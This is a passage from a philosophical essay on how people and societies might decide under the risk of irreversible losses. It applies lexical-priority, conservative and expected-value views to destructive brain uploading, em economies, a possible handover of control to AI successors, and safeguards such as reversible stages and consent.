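This objection is weaker when the loss can happen only once. Each wrongful conviction harms another person, but humanity can lose its capacity for friendship only once, so it makes some sense to limit the total risk. It is harder to decide whether the limit should include risks already taken. If it does, a society with a 1% limit that took one step a week, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of the loss, would have to stop in under two years. If it doesn't, the society could accept a 1% risk every year, and after 300 years the chance that friendship was gone would be about 95%.

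Another reply limits the risk to each individual. Huemer objects by imagining a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer. Under a limit of 10% per person, the soldier would have to destroy the city and kill a million innocent people, because each resident of the ten cities faced only a 10% risk.

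The absolutist could instead forbid only intentional destruction, since people usually know what they intend. Engineers would then be forbidden to set out to abolish grief, but allowed to build an economy in which grief disappeared as a side effect. The rule would permit most of the losses that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because nobody intends them. The uncertainty also returns when people don't know what they are destroying, as when an operator deliberately deletes a program that has a 5% chance of being a person.

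The most promising reply, from the philosopher Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), is to rank options first by their chance of the grave loss and consider lesser goods only to break ties. Some option always has the lowest risk, so at least one is always permitted. A doctor choosing between three equally effective drugs, with a 20%, a 1% and a minuscule chance of killing the patient, should give the third. Treating the loss as infinitely bad doesn't work, because a 1% chance of it would then be exactly as bad as a 20% chance.

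But on this ranking, nobody should drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, because the drive might kill someone. Smith therefore lets people ignore sufficiently small risks. This creates a loophole, since people can divide any risk into smaller ones. The chance of losing human music on any given day may be negligible, but someone who ignores it every day ignores the whole risk.

To close the loophole, Smith proposes that we judge whether a risk is negligible by how much explanation the bad outcome would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need a special explanation, but picking the one poisoned pill at random from a pile would not, however large the pile. On this measure, the risk of suffering either of two losses is no greater than the larger of the two risks, so if two steps are each safe enough, taking both is too.

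That solves the problem of the two 0.6% steps, but it also means that some very unlikely losses can't be ignored. If competition between digital minds eliminated play, the explanation would be the ordinary one that Bostrom gave in 2004. People may also have little idea which outcomes of a new technology are normal. Smith offers a model for absolute priorities but doesn't argue that anything deserves absolute priority.

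Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends probability thresholds by deriving one. He imagines having tickets to a game and dimly remembering a promise to help a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any displeasure. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to turn out at least as good as any given standard, so he should paint. Below 50%, the game is more likely than painting to be at least as good as an enjoyable afternoon that breaks no promise, so the argument no longer rules out going. This justifies the threshold, but it would protect humanity poorly, since it gives no reason to refuse a 49% chance of losing human music.

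Huemer would replace absolute priority with a weighing view, in which the grave loss has a large but finite weight, multiplied by its chance of happening. For people who want to keep the no-loss view, the best option is Smith's ranking, under which they would choose the course least likely to cause the loss and use gains only to break ties.

### What waiting is worth

People who weigh gains against losses also have a reason for caution when a loss is permanent. Suppose a society could remove jealousy from every mind. There is an even chance that this would improve life by 10 units per generation, and an even chance that it would make life worse by 8 units, because friendship turns out to depend on jealousy. One generation of research would settle which is true. Over two generations, the options compare as follows:

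| Policy | If the change is good | If the change is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way back | 20 | −16 | 2 |
| Act now, and undo it after one generation if it is bad | 20 | −8 | 6 |
| Wait one generation, then act only if it is good | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is worth 5, while acting now is worth 2 if the change is permanent and 6 if people can undo it. Waiting is therefore better only if the change is permanent. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value, and it depends on learning something. If the research settled nothing, the society would face the same gamble a generation later, with only one generation left to benefit, and waiting would be worth 1.

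Waiting also does harm. In this example, if delay did more than 3 units of harm, acting at once would be better even if it could not be reversed. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* puts human deaths at 57 million a year. If uploading could have saved one in ten of those people, a twenty-year delay would lead to 114 million preventable deaths. These people would already have existed, so their deaths count on a person-affecting view too.

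A pause can also preserve what is wrong with the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on farms, and think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They worry that people could hold on to early 21st-century values and miss the moral progress that would come from further reflection. A society could also become so afraid of moral error that its caution does great harm.

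Enforcing a pause might itself cause a permanent loss. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would cut the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. Its authoritarian rule would also make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone who ranks options first by the chance of extinction would still accept the government.

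No policy avoids all these dangers, partly because people disagree about what counts as a danger. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that settling other star systems might be a catastrophe for some environmentalists and for people who care most about preventing suffering. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would say that leaving those systems as a nature reserve wastes most of what the future could contain. Waiting keeps both possibilities open for a while, but waiting forever would leave the systems as a reserve.

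### One person offered destructive uploading

A woman in good health can have her brain scanned and destroyed so that an em can wake up with her memories. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that she should refuse even if she thinks it would probably work. He calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following an English rule book. People outside would think he understood Chinese, but he would only be matching shapes, and Searle thought computers do no more than this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to be conscious. The woman faces four possibilities:

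| Choice | If Kurzweil is right | If Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her brain | She lives, with modest enhancements | She lives, with modest enhancements |
| Upload | She lives, with vast enhancements | She is dead |

Agar argues as follows:

1. She can't be sure that Searle is wrong, since informed people disagree.
2. If he is right, uploading kills her.
3. Death would cost her a great deal, because treatments that leave the brain intact will probably offer very long and healthy lives before uploading is possible.
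4. The vast enhancements would be worth little more to her than the modest ones.
5. She should therefore refuse, even if she thinks there is only a 20% chance that Searle is right.

Unlike Pascal's wager about God, this wager involves no infinite reward, so the choice depends on the probabilities and the value of each outcome. Suppose a woman considering uploading values staying as she is at 100 and death at 0. If uploading has a 20% chance of failing and killing her, it is the better choice only if she values success at more than 125. If there is also a 20% chance that a conscious emulation would be someone else, she must value success at more than about 156.

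Most of the argument's force comes from the fourth step, where Agar compares enhancements to lottery prizes. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would satisfy most of the desires a person has now. Vast ones might remove some of those desires, such as a parent's wish to protect her children.

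One reply is that present desires are a poor guide to unfamiliar goods. People who have never heard music have few desires that only music could satisfy, but hearing it might still enrich their lives enormously. If the em's life would be worth 1,000 to the person choosing, a 20% chance of death doesn't justify refusing.

She might also hope for better evidence before deciding. Surgeons could replace small parts of her brain and ask her whether anything had changed. Agar compares her to a patient with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies forgotten names. If the implants did her thinking, she would perform as well as before and might not notice that her mind was shrinking. Anyone persuaded by Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement will doubt that she could miss such a loss, and will put the chance of failure well below 20%.

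The wager is also limited to what is good for her. A mother who wanted above all to support her children might upload because the em could earn money for them even if it felt nothing.

Agar allows an exception for people who are about to die. If the woman has terminal cancer and the rest of her life is worth only 5, success has to be worth just over 6. His third step therefore depends on long healthy lives becoming possible before uploading does. If uploading comes first, many more people will be in her position.

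The three stances agree about her more than one might expect. Someone who refuses to lose any person would tell her to keep her brain while she is healthy, however wonderful the em's life might be. If she were dying, they should favour the scan, because a small chance of survival is better than none. A no-loss view that protects only the species or human traits doesn't apply to a single person's upload.

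Cohen's conservative bias gives her a further reason to refuse while she is well, because the em might merely replace her. With the illustrative multiplier of 1.5 and a 20% chance that the em feels nothing, a replacement's life would have to be worth more than 187 to justify destroying her. This reason weakens as she dies, because there is less and less left to preserve. A person who weighs the possible loss would do Agar's calculation with her own numbers.

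If the scan left her brain intact, she could upload without risking death. Agar still advises caution, because he doubts that humans and uploads could keep a stable social agreement if the uploads' powers grew ever faster while the humans' barely changed. Her decision to upload could therefore add to a danger for everyone, even if the procedure was safe for her.

### A society deciding whether to allow an em economy

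A country is considering whether to let firms copy ems freely. It might gain billions of good lives and great wealth, but competition could eliminate much of the variety and leisure of human life.

Someone who refuses to lose that variety would ban the em economy if a ban gave the lowest chance of losing the variety. Whether it does depends on what other countries do. If they would go ahead anyway, a country that banned the em economy might only give up its influence over how ems live, and strict regulation might be less risky. A worldwide ban would be more effective, but Hanson thinks it would require intrusive surveillance. Someone who wants to protect both variety and freedom would then have to choose which comes first, and couldn't use Smith's ranking to decide.

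Cohen's bias allows additions but not replacements, so a conservative could accept the economy if its rules kept ems from pricing humans out of land and energy. But the bias would also protect the ems, so the country couldn't treat them as an experiment to switch off if it went badly.

The weighing view favours a trial if the country can learn enough from it. The country could begin with a few thousand ems, limit the number of copies and keep their pay well above the cost of running them. If the results were bad, it could stop making new ems and let the existing ones live out their lives.

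A small trial might not reveal the main danger, the fall in wages that Hanson expects once many originals compete to be copied. A trial with high pay and few copies could go well without showing what would happen when those protections ended. A trial might also produce plenty of evidence but leave humans little time to respond, because if ems thought a thousand times faster than humans, a one-year trial would contain a thousand years of em history.

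### Humanity deciding whether to hand over control

A handover to AI successors would be harder to reverse than an em economy, because humans could take back control only if the AIs let them. Forethought treats a handover, whether voluntary or not, as a key moment of lock-in, when an arrangement of power or values becomes effectively permanent.

Suppose a future under human control would be worth 30, on a scale from 0 to 100. A handover has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 70 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing, perhaps because the AIs feel nothing. Its expected value is 42, so someone who weighs the loss against the gain would accept it if this were the only opportunity. A conservative who applied the multiplier of 1.5 to human self-government would require more than 45, and so would refuse.

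Suppose that a century of study would show which kind of AIs these were. People could then hand over control only to the good kind, and waiting would be worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30, or 54. The weigher should wait unless the chance of a disaster destroying everything in the meantime was above about 22%. Arguments that successors could surpass humanity are reasons to raise the 70, but they don't lower the 40% chance of failure, which is why waiting is valuable.

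Whether a person who refuses all loss should accept the handover to AIs depends on what she wants to protect. If she wants people to keep the ability to direct their own history, she must reject the handover, since it is certain to end that ability. She might have to accept it if she wants human beings to survive, because the AIs could be better than human governments at preventing a deadly plague. If she wants both, she can't decide by refusing all loss, because either choice could lose one of them.

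### Four safeguards

Since the three stances often recommend different choices, people who hold them may find it easier to agree on safeguards than on a destination.

Moving in reversible stages appeals to weighers because it keeps options open, and to the other two groups because it makes permanent loss less likely. Forethought suggests reauthorisation clauses in major treaties, including those on the rights of digital minds, so that an agreement lapses unless governments renew it. It also suggests a temporary ban on settling space. Stages work well for mistakes that people notice and regret, but they don't prevent a loss that takes away the wish to go back, such as editing out a love of music. A government may also come to depend on AI so much that it can no longer manage without it, even though it can still repeal each law.

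Requiring consent protects individuals from being scanned, edited or replaced against their will, but it doesn't prevent losses that result from many people's free choices. If every couple in a small language community decides to raise its children in English, the language dies even though nobody has been wronged. The species could end in the same way. Consent also has to cover what actually happens. The Brain Preservation Foundation notes that current contracts for donating brains to research include no question about whether donors would want anyone to retrieve their memories or revive them. An em made from such a brain might wake into a life that the donor never agreed to.

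Places kept for unmodified humans would preserve human bodies, families and ways of life, while people elsewhere could still become digital. A conservative would value these places for what they keep, and a weigher might value them as insurance in case the ems turn out to feel nothing. But such places wouldn't preserve human control over the wider world. Their inhabitants would depend on their neighbours' goodwill and might have no say in decisions that affected them, even if they had a generous share of resources. Nor would these places help someone who leaves and dies in the scanner, and children born there may have as little choice about their way of life as an em has.

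Archives could reduce how much is lost by waiting. If doctors preserved the brains of people who died during a pause, a later society might be able to revive them. The Brain Preservation Foundation advocates making preservation available to everyone who wants it, on the theory that a person is a pattern of information and not a particular piece of matter. It acknowledges that researchers have confirmed memory preservation only in primitive ways, in very simple organisms. If animalism is true, even a perfect archive would save only a record of the person.

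Archives of cultures are easier to make, but they fail in a different way, because a library could hold every recording of a language that no one dreams or argues in any more. Stored brains might likewise contain everything needed to bring back people who grieved, joked and loved music, but that would happen only if someone in the later society still wanted to meet them.
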